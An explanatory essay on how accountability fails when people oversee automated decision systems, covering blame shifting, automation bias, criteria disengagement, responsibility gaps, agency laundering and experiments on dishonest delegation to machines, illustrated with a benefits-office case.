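# Types of accountability failure when people oversee automated decisions

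## What accountability requires of the people who oversee automated decisions

Human oversight of automated decisions means having a person supervise software that makes or recommends decisions about people or actions. Such software, called an automated decision system, may help decide who receives a social benefit, who gets a job interview, whether a bank grants credit and what a medical scan shows. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), includes both systems that learn from data and systems that follow fixed rules written by a programmer.

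An overseer approves, monitors or reviews what an automated system does, and may override it by rejecting or changing its output. Organisations appoint overseers partly to catch mistakes and partly so that someone can answer for a decision that harms a person. Software cannot answer for a decision because, as *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. But the EDPS warns that adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability. Accountability can fail because people shift blame on purpose, over-rely on the system without noticing, or lose touch with the standards a decision should meet. The word "accountability" has a loose everyday meaning and a stricter one in political science.

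### Bovens's definition

The stricter meaning comes from Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of how European Union institutions answer for their conduct. Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", covering everything from transparency to courteous service. He defined accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

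Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office is handling an application for housing support. The office's system compares the applicant's declared income with payroll records, finds a higher figure in the records and recommends refusal. The caseworker agrees and sends a refusal letter. But the employer had entered one month's wages twice, and the payslips in the file show it. The applicant appeals to a tribunal.

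The tribunal first needs an actor to hold to account. If the letter carries no name, and neither the caseworker nor the office accepts the refusal as its own, the applicant has no one to bring the complaint against. Bovens calls the general difficulty the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with its most senior official and leave the rest to the chain of command, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens finds the last approach the most morally adequate. Holding the organisation to account is easier, because the forum need not establish which official did what. In the housing case, the tribunal could deal with the office, whose managers could then question the caseworker.

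Without a forum, the caseworker might still write an honest note for the file, but nobody would have the job of reacting to it. An office that puts its system's error rates online is transparent, and a forum may later find the figures useful, but Bovens does not count publishing them as accountability because no specific forum has to scrutinise them.

Accountability also requires the caseworker to explain the decision. "The system recommended refusal" describes what happened but doesn't justify it. To justify the refusal, the caseworker would have to say why the payroll records deserved more trust than the applicant's own statement. If the caseworker has no obligation to do so, the tribunal sees only the outcome and has to guess at the reasons.

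A tribunal that cannot ask questions has to accept the explanation it is given. If the caseworker wrote that the applicant's income exceeded the limit, the tribunal could not challenge the statement, even though one question about the payslips would expose the double entry. If the tribunal can ask questions but has no power to judge, the applicant learns about the double entry, but no one declares the refusal wrong.

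Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information, though the forum need not impose any. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress without being able to punish anyone, and because a forum may reward good conduct. In the housing case, the consequences could include a reversal of the refusal, a reprimand or bad publicity. If no consequences are possible, the office can admit the mistake and still repeat it.

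Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, which distinguishes it from control. A manager's order to follow the system controls caseworkers' conduct but does not ask them to justify it. Accountability can still change conduct in advance. A caseworker who expects the tribunal to ask about payslips has a reason to open the file before signing the letter.

### Moral responsibility, legal liability and cause

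People often use "accountable", "responsible" and "liable" interchangeably. The housing case shows why it helps to distinguish them from one another and from the question of what caused the harm.

The employer's clerk, the programmers who wrote the comparison rule, the manager who bought the system and the caseworker all contributed causally to the refusal. Who contributed causally is a matter of fact, and it is rarely just one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed. The investigators Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to blame a single person, because each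 contribution alone might not have been fatal.

Moral responsibility concerns whether praise or blame is appropriate. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophical accounts share three conditions: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, knew or could have known what might follow, and was free to act differently. The caseworker signed the refusal and had access to the payslips, so the first two conditions seem easy to meet. The third depends on working conditions that the letter does not describe.

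Legal liability concerns who must pay or suffer a penalty under the law. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, as described in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, liability typically requires that an act caused the harm, that the agent was at fault because the act made harm inappropriately likely, and that the harm was of the sort the act made likely. Actual rules vary. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) leaves the allocation of liability to each jurisdiction and its institutions, and holds that no general theory of how people think can settle it. In the housing case, the office might owe the applicant back payments while the caseworker owes nothing.

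People can be held accountable even if they meet neither set of conditions. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) note that a forum may call on people who did not directly cause a harm, because of their wealth, their ability to explain or their place in the hierarchy. The head of the benefits office may have to explain the refusal without ever having seen the application. Cooper and colleagues add that being to blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor, though someone can be accountable without being to blame.

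*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of oversight, also puts accountability before blame. Others can first demand an answer from a responsible person, and blame enters only if the answer fails. If the payslips had been missing from the file and the applicant had ignored two requests for them, the caseworker would still have been fully accountable, but could have given the tribunal a good answer and would not have been blameworthy at all.

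The difference between accountability and liability matters in practice. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, observed that the search for someone to pay tends to stop once a payer is found, and no one else is then held responsible. In her view, accountability applies to everyone involved in the outcome.

### Three positions for an overseer

An overseer can approve each decision, monitor a running system or review decisions afterwards. The caseworker's role is to approve, because the system only makes recommendations and no refusal goes out until a person has agreed to it.

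If the office let the system send refusals by itself, an overseer might instead watch the decisions and step in when something looked wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into monitoring, which is observing the system's behaviour against some benchmark, and intervening, which can mean correcting an output, halting the process or passing the case to someone else. A person can monitor a system without being able to intervene. Intervening requires enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to carry it out.

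The reviewer examines decisions after they have taken effect, either because an affected person complains or as part of an audit. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that auditors examine a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10%, and include both positive and negative outcomes in the sample. In the benefits office, a sample of refusals only would miss any payment that the system should have refused.

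The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still act before an output takes effect. This is a good argument for single decisions, but it is weaker for faults that no single decision reveals. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which an overseer may have to assess across many decisions over days or weeks. A caseworker who sees thirty files a day could sensibly approve each output and never notice that the system refuses one group more often than another. One person can also do both kinds of oversight. For example, a radiologist may correct the system's report on a patient and then tell the developers that the same error recurs.

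European Union law uses all these positions, under different names. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Schwemer and Koivisto, Verfassungsblog, 2025) distinguishes human oversight from human review. Human oversight, under Article 14 of the AI Act, means that people supervise a system. Human review, under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, means that qualified staff handle complaints about content an online platform's software has already removed. Human intervention, under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, falls between the two and is a safeguard for people about whom a machine has made a significant decision. Schwemer and Koivisto argue that the provisions need a shared vocabulary, and that it remains unclear what a person's presence is meant to achieve in each.

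A single law can combine several positions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). A summary in the National Law Review says that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and that platforms must share an evaluation of how automated decisions affect working conditions with workers' representatives. The law firm Ogletree Deakins adds that a platform has two weeks to reply in writing when a worker challenges a decision.

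### What an overseer should add

Lawmakers who require a human overseer rarely say what purpose that person should serve. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine possible purposes. Some, such as slowing a process down or preserving someone's job, have nothing to do with better decisions. The purpose they call corrective includes both catching errors and adjusting a decision to the individual case. Others, such as giving reasons and protecting dignity, concern whether people affected by a decision have someone to ask about it.

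The most obvious task for overseers is catching errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, charged them with fraud and, if they did not reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The difference may not be due to the reviewers, since the cases they saw may have differed from the rest. Even if it was due to them, they still let through many false accusations. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

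An overseer may also apply judgement when the system's answer is right in general but wrong for a particular person. Crootof and colleagues describe software that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available. The estimate does not hold for a patient who refuses transfusions on religious grounds, but a physician who knows the patient can adjust it. Similarly, in benefits work, the EDPS says a system should hand a case over to a person when income records conflict with what the applicant declared, or when there is undocumented hardship.

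Finally, an overseer gives the affected person someone to ask about the decision. A refused applicant who hears a reason can decide whether to accept the refusal or contest it. Some writers also argue that leaving a serious decision to a machine fails to treat the applicant with the respect due to a person. An explanation helps the applicant only if the overseer understands why the system recommended refusal. Otherwise, it is little more than what Crootof and colleagues call "a post hoc rationalization", which even a well-meaning caseworker could give for a wrong refusal.

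All of this supposes that the overseer has the power, information and time to change the outcome, which many overseers lack.

### Decision criteria

An overseer needs decision criteria to say that a system has made an error or that a refusal was unjustified. These criteria are the legal, professional or organisational standards that a decision, or the system producing it, should meet. They are part of accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the scholar Olsen, who includes in accountability "formulating and applying normative standards for assessing conduct".

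The American guarantee of due process is a legal example. Before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, it must in practice give that person notice and an opportunity to be heard. An overseer at the Michigan agency who applied this criterion would have had to ask whether the accused had received the questionnaire. Even an accurate fraud finding can fail this criterion if the accused never had a chance to reply.

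Radiologists, for example, grade mammograms on a shared scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). When software suggests a grade, the radiologist's task is to decide whether the image meets the scale's description of that grade. A radiologist who considers only whether the software is usually right has not done this.

Criteria apply to whole systems too. Gaube and colleagues list legal standards, professional norms and performance thresholds set in advance as benchmarks for monitoring. A hospital might require that its software miss no more than a stated share of tumours, and it would have to check results from many mammograms to know whether the software meets that criterion.

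The criteria also depend on who is judging. Courts apply statutes and precedent, while a disciplinary tribunal applies the code of the profession. Auditors may look at efficiency as well as legality. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because an actor who answers to several forums may satisfy one and fail another. For example, a benefits office that refuses every doubtful claim may satisfy an auditor looking for overpayments but lose before a tribunal that checks whether anyone read the payslips.

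## Three ways accountability fails: on purpose, without noticing and by default

The tribunal in the housing case asks why nobody acted on the payslips. Any of three failures could have led to the applicant getting the same refusal letter. The caseworker may have noticed the double entry, signed the refusal anyway to save time, and then told the tribunal that the system had made the decision. The caseworker may instead have trusted the system's figure so readily that opening the file never seemed necessary. Or the caseworker may never have heard of a rule requiring someone to read the payslips when income records conflict.

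Nguyen and colleagues distinguish deliberate, unconscious and default failures of accountability. In blame shifting, which they call blame deflection, someone deliberately moves accountability to a machine, a supplier, a user or another convenient target. Automation bias is the unconscious tendency to use an automated output in place of one's own checking. Criteria disengagement is the failure by default, in which people do not know, consult or apply the criteria that govern the decision or the system.

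### How Nguyen and colleagues built their framework

The three types come from a larger framework of conditions under which nobody can answer for an AI system. In March 2026, the researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for peer-reviewed papers in English that mentioned AI or algorithms together with a word such as "unaccountable". They got 472 results and kept 14 after screening titles and abstracts. They then followed citations in both directions, which brought the total to 31 papers, and kept 15 after reading the full texts.

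They then coded the papers, labelling each relevant passage with the condition it described. They drew seven conditions, including opacity and scapegoating, from the first two papers, and revised the list as they worked through the other 13. By the end, they had 315 labelled passages and 19 themes in nine categories.

The team then turned to 27 interviews with AI professionals, which it had originally conducted for a broader project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a sociotechnical one, which concerns how people and technology work together. The interviews supplied another 248 passages, which led the team to merge some themes, split others and add two that none of the papers had contained. The new themes were the assertion that nobody can punish an AI system and criteria disengagement. The final framework has 20 themes, which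 the researchers also turned into diagnostic questions.

One member of the team coded all the interviews. The team did not measure how often two people chose the same label, arguing that such statistics suit a fixed list of labels and that theirs was still changing. Instead, all the authors reviewed the labels in regular meetings, which led them to rename "moral buffering" as "automation bias" after one author found the first term ambiguous. But discussing one person's coding is a weaker check than having a second person code the same transcripts independently. This matters most for criteria disengagement, because all the evidence for it comes from the interviews.

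| How accountability fails | Theme in the study | Category in the study | Passages in the 15 papers | Passages in the 27 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Blame deflection | Accountability displacement | 20 | 13 |
| Without noticing | Automation bias | Accountability displacement | 14 | 4 |
| By default | Criteria disengagement | Regulatory gap | 0 | 20 |

Nguyen and colleagues caution that these counts indicate "empirical grounding rather than prevalence". They measure how much text supports a theme, not how often the failure happens, so they don't establish that automation bias is rare in practice or that criteria disengagement is common. One interviewee can supply several passages. The team chose interviewees for their range of perspectives rather than at random, and wrote the interview questions for the broader project, so the interviewers did not ask systematically about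 each condition. The count for automation bias may also be low because people who over-rely on a system without noticing are badly placed to report it.

Most of the interviewees were engineers, data scientists or researchers, and none had a job title, such as caseworker or clinician, that suggests approving individual decisions. The 20 passages on criteria disengagement are therefore better evidence about the people who build AI systems than about the people who oversee the systems' decisions. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to healthcare or criminal justice, where different rules govern accountability.

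### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Earlier writers classified accountability failures on a different basis from this study. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that make it hard to hold anyone accountable for harm involving computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited these barriers for machine learning.

One barrier is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also discussed. Machine learning adds more contributors, because a company may build its product on a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the product then discriminates against some applicants, the fault may lie with either company or both.

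Nissenbaum called another barrier "bugs". Developers describe software errors as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented, so nobody answers for them. A further barrier is "the computer as scapegoat", where people blame the machine itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which causes the injury but has no intent. The remaining barrier, ownership without liability, arises when companies claim property rights in their software but use licences and terms of service to disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

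Cooper and colleagues show how developers can switch between excuses. Suppose a system detects tumours with 94% accuracy and misses one patient's cancer. The developers can say the miss falls within the expected error rate. If a forum doesn't accept this as an answer for the individual patient, they can call the mistake a bug. If the forum rejects that too, they can go back to the error rate.

The barriers differ in what they hide from a forum. Many hands makes it hard to see who caused the harm, "bugs" makes it hard to see whether anyone was at fault, and scapegoating draws attention to something that cannot bear blame. Nissenbaum recognised that people may fail to come forward because they are puzzled or because they want to avoid blame, and Cooper and colleagues write that blaming a machine can be "strategic or inadvertent". But neither sorts the barriers by intent. A developer who sincerely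 believes that an error was unavoidable contributes to the same barrier as one who knows better.

Criteria disengagement has no clear place among the four items on Nissenbaum's list. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing and responsibility came closer by adding "poor articulation of norms" to the list, according to an outline in Queensborough Community College's *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*. But a vague rule is a different problem from a clear rule that nobody reads. Nguyen and colleagues separate the two, with a theme for laws and regulations that are themselves unclear or contested.

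### The four responsibility gaps

A second tradition began in 2004, when the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning machine will do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, replied that there are at least four gaps and some also arise with software that does not learn. They sorted the gaps by the kind of responsibility that is missing.

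In a culpability gap, harm occurs but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. One example is an avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their reasons to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis. A public accountability gap is the same problem between citizens and public bodies. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from a case manager the citizen could meet to programmers and data analysts, who often work for a private contractor that will not disclose how its system works.

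The active responsibility gap concerns preventing harm rather than answering for it afterwards. It arises when the people who design, control or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that limiting a product's effects on privacy is somebody else's job. They also describe soldiers who know the laws of war but break them when using a new weapon, because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

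The technology manager is much like the caseworker who has never heard of the payslip rule. Nguyen and colleagues found criteria disengagement in none of their 15 papers, but a similar idea, the active responsibility gap, had already appeared in a paper outside their sample. Criteria disengagement is narrower, because the active responsibility gap covers both people who do not know about a duty and people who know about it but fail to carry it out.

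Both older schemes remain in use. For example, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) applies the four gaps to drone swarms in disaster response. Other researchers divide the subject differently. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) names "induced acceptance" and "acceptance through ignorance" as threats to a public servant's ability to answer for a decision. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) groups risks by the stage of work at which they appear, from dividing up tasks to long-term adoption.

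### Why state of mind matters for remedies

Asking about a caseworker's state of mind helps a benefits office decide how to prevent the next wrong refusal. A caseworker who saw the double entry and blamed the system does not need training on payslips, but might act differently if a tribunal refused to accept the excuse and could impose consequences. The threat of consequences is less obviously useful for a caseworker who over-relied on the system and honestly believes that the check took place. The office might do better to change what appears on that caseworker's screen or allow more time for each file. A caseworker who has never heard of the rule needs to learn it, and the office needs to build it into the daily procedure. Nguyen and colleagues also note that new standards do not help practitioners who are unaware that standards exist.

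The older schemes can point to remedies too. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified audits of AI agents to address the culpability and public accountability gaps. These audits would supply evidence of what happened and what caused it. A log showing that nobody opened the payslips would help the tribunal, but it would look the same whether the caseworker over-relied on the system or did not know the rule, so the office would still have to find out which it was.

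A remedy for one failure can also make another worse. Ahmed and colleagues warn that detailed explanations of an AI system's output, meant to increase transparency, can overload people and encourage automation bias. If the benefits office attached three pages of reasons to every recommendation so that caseworkers could answer the tribunal's questions, some caseworkers might check the files even less.

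Longo, like Nguyen and colleagues, links the response to the reason for a failure. Longo draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who distinguishes between people who were overloaded or not competent, people who culpably broke a norm, and people who reasonably disagree about the norm itself. Longo argues that reviews after an incident should make these distinctions, so that organisations neither scapegoat individuals nor conclude that "the system did it". The three types of failure leave out Sie's last group. For example, a caseworker who knows the payslip rule, thinks it unfair and openly declines to follow it is not shifting blame, over-relying on the system or out of touch with the criteria.

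The classification by state of mind is also much less developed than the framework around it. Nguyen and colleagues state it in one sentence of their discussion, as one of several ways their framework extends earlier work. They did not code passages as deliberate, unconscious or by default. They give one theme as an example of each type and do not assign the other 17 themes to any type. As the table shows, the three examples come from two categories. Blame deflection and automation bias are listed as ways of displacing accountability, whereas criteria disengagement is listed under gaps in regulation.

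Their definition of automation bias is also unusual. They say AI systems remove the conditions for moral reasoning in the people who defer to them, which is a stronger claim than that people check less. They comment briefly on how each of the 20 conditions might be resolved, but they do not work out which settings produce each type of failure or test which remedies suit it. Evidence on both questions has to come from other research on blame, over-reliance and professional standards.

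### Whether some failures are beyond repair

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave nobody who could answer for a decision, however hard everyone tries. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". They say earlier research mostly treats accountability failures as obstacles that better standards, audits and institutions can remove.

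The argument rests on the philosopher John Searle's account of institutional roles. The position of company director, for example, exists only because an institution's rules create it and confer it on people who are expected to be capable of the job. Expertise alone does not make someone a director. Nguyen and colleagues hold that being accountable is a status of the same kind, which institutions confer on actors capable of answering to a forum. If an arrangement contains no such actor, the forum has nobody to hold to account.

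They place their 20 conditions on a continuum:

- Accountability is practically achievable if existing measures are enough. A company in which every team assumes that another team is responsible can name someone and keep proper records.
- Accountability is theoretically achievable if someone would have to change the arrangement itself. Large enough fines could stop companies from putting profit before accountability, but the companies that benefit will resist them.
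- Accountability is conceptually unachievable if no possible arrangement would help. A legislature could make an AI system a legal person, but the system still could not experience punishment or remorse. All a government can do is make people liable regardless of fault, or restrict where the system operates.

None of the three types of failure belongs in the last group. Existing measures can deal with blame shifting that works through a product's default settings, but companies will be able to rely on disclaimers until liability rules change. Designers already have ways to prompt users to think for themselves, but workplaces that reward speed and deference are harder to change. Nguyen and colleagues place criteria disengagement entirely in the middle group, because no current structure connects practitioners with the standards.

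Nguyen and colleagues say that no effort can achieve accountability while a configuration persists, but a reformer could object that reform changes the configuration. They also say that existing measures can resolve some of the conditions they describe within current institutions. Both claims can be true only if naming a responsible person already counts as a new configuration, and in that case much of what they call constitutive unaccountability is ordinary mismanagement. They even class accountability as conceptually unachievable in some cases where no applicable law exists yet, although a legislature could pass one.

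Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the four barriers result from how companies produce and sell software and are not essential features of it. Their example is research on algorithmic fairness, in which many computer scientists treated discriminatory outputs as something to correct instead of dismissing them as bugs. Cooper and colleagues also recommend strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm must compensate the victim even if nobody can prove fault.

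Scholars have long disagreed about gaps in responsibility for automated decisions. Matthias thought that society must give up either learning machines or human responsibility for what they do, a position that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call fatalism. They reply that a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be to blame for the resulting deaths, even if nobody could have predicted what the weapon would do, because the commander is responsible for the decision to use it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) mentions scholars who doubt that such gaps exist, because moral institutions are flexible enough to adapt. In contrast, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contains a proof that accountability is impossible for groups of people and AI agents under formally specified conditions. A regulator could respond by trying to keep real systems outside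 those conditions.

A fairly narrow claim survives the objection. Only three of the 20 conditions belong wholly in the conceptually unachievable group, and all three concern an AI system as the one that has to answer. In the housing case, the software doesn't have to answer, because the tribunal can call the office to account. The continuum is more useful for showing how much has to change to fix a failure. The office can name a responsible caseworker and teach the payslip rule without anyone's permission. But if its supplier's contract disclaims all liability for wrong matches, the office will need a new contract or a change in the law.

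## Deliberate blame shifting: how it is done and whether it works

The caseworker who saw the double entry and signed the wrong refusal anyway can tell the tribunal that the system made the decision. This excuse takes no preparation. But when an organisation signs a contract, chooses a system or explains the system to the public, it can also arrange in advance who will take the blame.

### Before any harm

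The benefits office's supplier may disclaim all liability for wrong matches, an example of what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. The office can do the same to its applicants, with a line on the form that makes them responsible for mistakes in their employers' records. Such terms shift blame when their purpose is to leave the applicant with nobody to complain to. But two organisations may also divide a risk openly so that each knows what it has to check, which can help a tribunal identify which one is responsible.

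An organisation can also choose a system that outsiders cannot examine. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, use the term "preemptive laundering" for setting up a system expressly to avoid accounting for its results. Choosing an opaque system does not prove this motive, since an office might buy one because it is cheap or accurate.

Calling a system objective also prepares an excuse. Maciej Cegłowski said at a conference in 2016 that machine learning is like "money laundering for bias". Suppose the police use software that predicts crime from past records, and those records reflect years of over-policing in Black communities. The software treats every record alike, so the police can call its predictions neutral without asking where the records came from.

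Organizations can even use a human overseer to shift blame. A manufacturer can blame the person supervising an automated car for a crash, even if that person had too little time to prevent it. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

### After the harm

Once the refusal turns out to be wrong, the benefits office can tell the tribunal that the software produced the figure, that the supplier's matching rule was faulty, that a junior caseworker should have opened the file, or that the applicant should have spotted the duplicate wages. The supplier can reply that the office chose to use the rule for refusals. All of these statements may be true, but they shift blame when the speaker knowingly offers them instead of explaining their own part.

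In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers on Facebook could target a category called "Jew hater". The category had more than 2,200 members, and Facebook's system suggested other categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook attributed the categories to both its software and its users, explaining that algorithms had created them from what users entered in their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company "never intended or anticipated" such a use. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was no doubt true, but object that it left out Facebook's decision to sell advertising with as little human checking as possible.

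A company can even blame something that cannot act, such as a market. Uber charges higher "surge" fares when many passengers want rides and few drivers are working. It uses its app to tell drivers when it expects a surge, but if enough of them respond, the surge disappears and they earn the normal rate. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the pricing system and sent the messages that brought the drivers out.

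### Agency laundering

The criticism of both companies is based on the concept of agency laundering, which Rubel, Castro and Pham set out in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). They compare it with money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with a lawful business's income so that all of it looks legal. Someone who launders agency similarly mixes their own decision with a process that looks respectable.

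Their first example involves no technology. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but fears the anger of the colleagues who teach it. The head gives the decision to a committee of people who already want the subject gone. When the colleagues complain, the head says the committee decided.

Rubel and colleagues turn this into five conditions, all of which must hold:

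1. A person or organisation is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives a process, a person or some other entity a causal role in that area.
3. It presents what that entity does, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or otherwise morally respectable.
4. By doing so, it obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible.

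They apply the conditions to Houston's school district, which used software called EVAAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test scores and dismissed some of those rated ineffective. The district was responsible for hiring and firing, so the first condition holds. It relied on EVAAS in these decisions, which gave the software a causal role, and defended it as a reliable measure of student progress.

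The fourth condition depends on that defence. Measuring how much pupils progress is different from measuring how much their teacher contributed. The American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on the test scores that such systems use. By repeatedly mentioning what EVAAS measured well, the district drew attention away from its own choice to dismiss teachers over results they largely did not control.

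The fifth condition concerns what the district told the dismissed teachers. It said they were ineffective, which EVAAS could not establish. The teachers also could not easily check their ratings, because each score depended on the others and recalculating one meant recalculating them all, which was very expensive.

The district might reply that it never hid its use of EVAAS, and Rubel and colleagues do allow for open delegation. A head of department who set up the committee out of a sincere belief in democratic decisions would only have to explain the choice to set it up. But to explain its choice to use EVAAS, the district would have to show that EVAAS measured teaching, and Rubel and colleagues think it did not. If it had measured teaching well, the same openly announced policy might not have been laundering in their view.

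Rubel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a criminal case in Wisconsin. A judge sentencing a man named Loomis referred to his score from COMPAS, a system that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge also gave other reasons, including conduct that Loomis had admitted and his behaviour under earlier supervision. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, but ruled that courts must support any use of the scores with independent factors and may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the ruling leaves responsibility with the trial court, so the fifth condition is not met.

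They concede that the judge may have been confabulating, which means sincerely giving reasons that were not the real ones. A judge who followed the score and then looked for supporting facts could write the same opinion as one who weighed the facts first.

### How much intent each idea requires

Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder agency by accident, though they think their definition allows it. If so, Houston's officials could have met all five conditions while sincerely believing in EVAAS. Agency laundering would then be broader than blame shifting, which is always deliberate.

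The economist Dan Davies describes the "accountability sink", a structure that may need no intent. An organisation hands decisions to a complex rule book or a set of standard procedures, and nobody can then identify the source of a mistake, according to a description of his book in Progressive Geographies' *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). Davies also gives a more precise test, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*: a structure is an accountability sink only if feedback from the people a decision affects cannot change how the system operates.

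A Working Library gives the example of a hotel company whose senior manager cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest arrives to find that the room is not ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to tell the manager what the cut has done. *Accountability sinks*, published on 250bpm, describes a case from 1999 in which 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport without import papers. Staff could not forward them to the customer in Athens, and nobody could correct the error and send them back. Airport staff put all of them in an industrial shredder.

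A manager could build an accountability sink on purpose, but one can also develop from many reasonable procedures. In an interview with New Books Network about *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies said that a system is not conscious and has no incentives, though it has "consistent patterns of response". The benefits office would contain a sink if it paid every applicant who won an appeal but never told the people who maintain the matching rule about those appeals. The same error would then recur even if every caseworker answered the tribunal honestly.

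Vesa and Tienari (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and rationalized unaccountability*, look at the beliefs that make such arrangements attractive. They define rationalized unaccountability as "an ideological state in which power and control are exerted algorithmically". Organisations come to want AI programs because they seem to promise radical change. Vesa and Tienari call this a populism of elites, in contrast to the populism of the masses. Their essay is critical theory and doesn't measure how often managers think this way.

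The belief that software decides more rationally than people can spread without anyone planning to escape blame. A director who holds it may hand decisions to software with a clear conscience. The head of department who picked the committee did plan to escape blame, while the hotel guest may face a system that came from neither a plan nor a belief. Penalties from an accountability forum may deter the head of department, but they will not fix an accountability sink that nobody designed.

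### What experiments on delegation show

Economists studied delegation between people before they studied delegation to machines. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, participants played a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give to another. Players who could appoint an agent to decide for them tended to choose the agents who gave least, and donations fell. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* summarises this experiment and work by Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with a person.

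*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a two as a six earned them an extra four cents. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report them, instructing it in one of three ways.

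| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

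A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results among them were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets a person avoid spelling out a lie such as "if the roll is one, report six". An official who tells a supplier to "reduce overpayments", without saying which claims to refuse, is in a similar position. But vagueness can't explain the whole effect, because honesty fell by about 20 points even among participants who had to write out every rule, a result the researchers had not expected.

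In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They did not ask the machines to cheat significantly more than they asked the humans to. A fourth study replaced the die with a tax, which went to the Red Cross, on money that participants had earned. People intended machines to declare about 83% of the income and humans to declare about 85%, a small difference.

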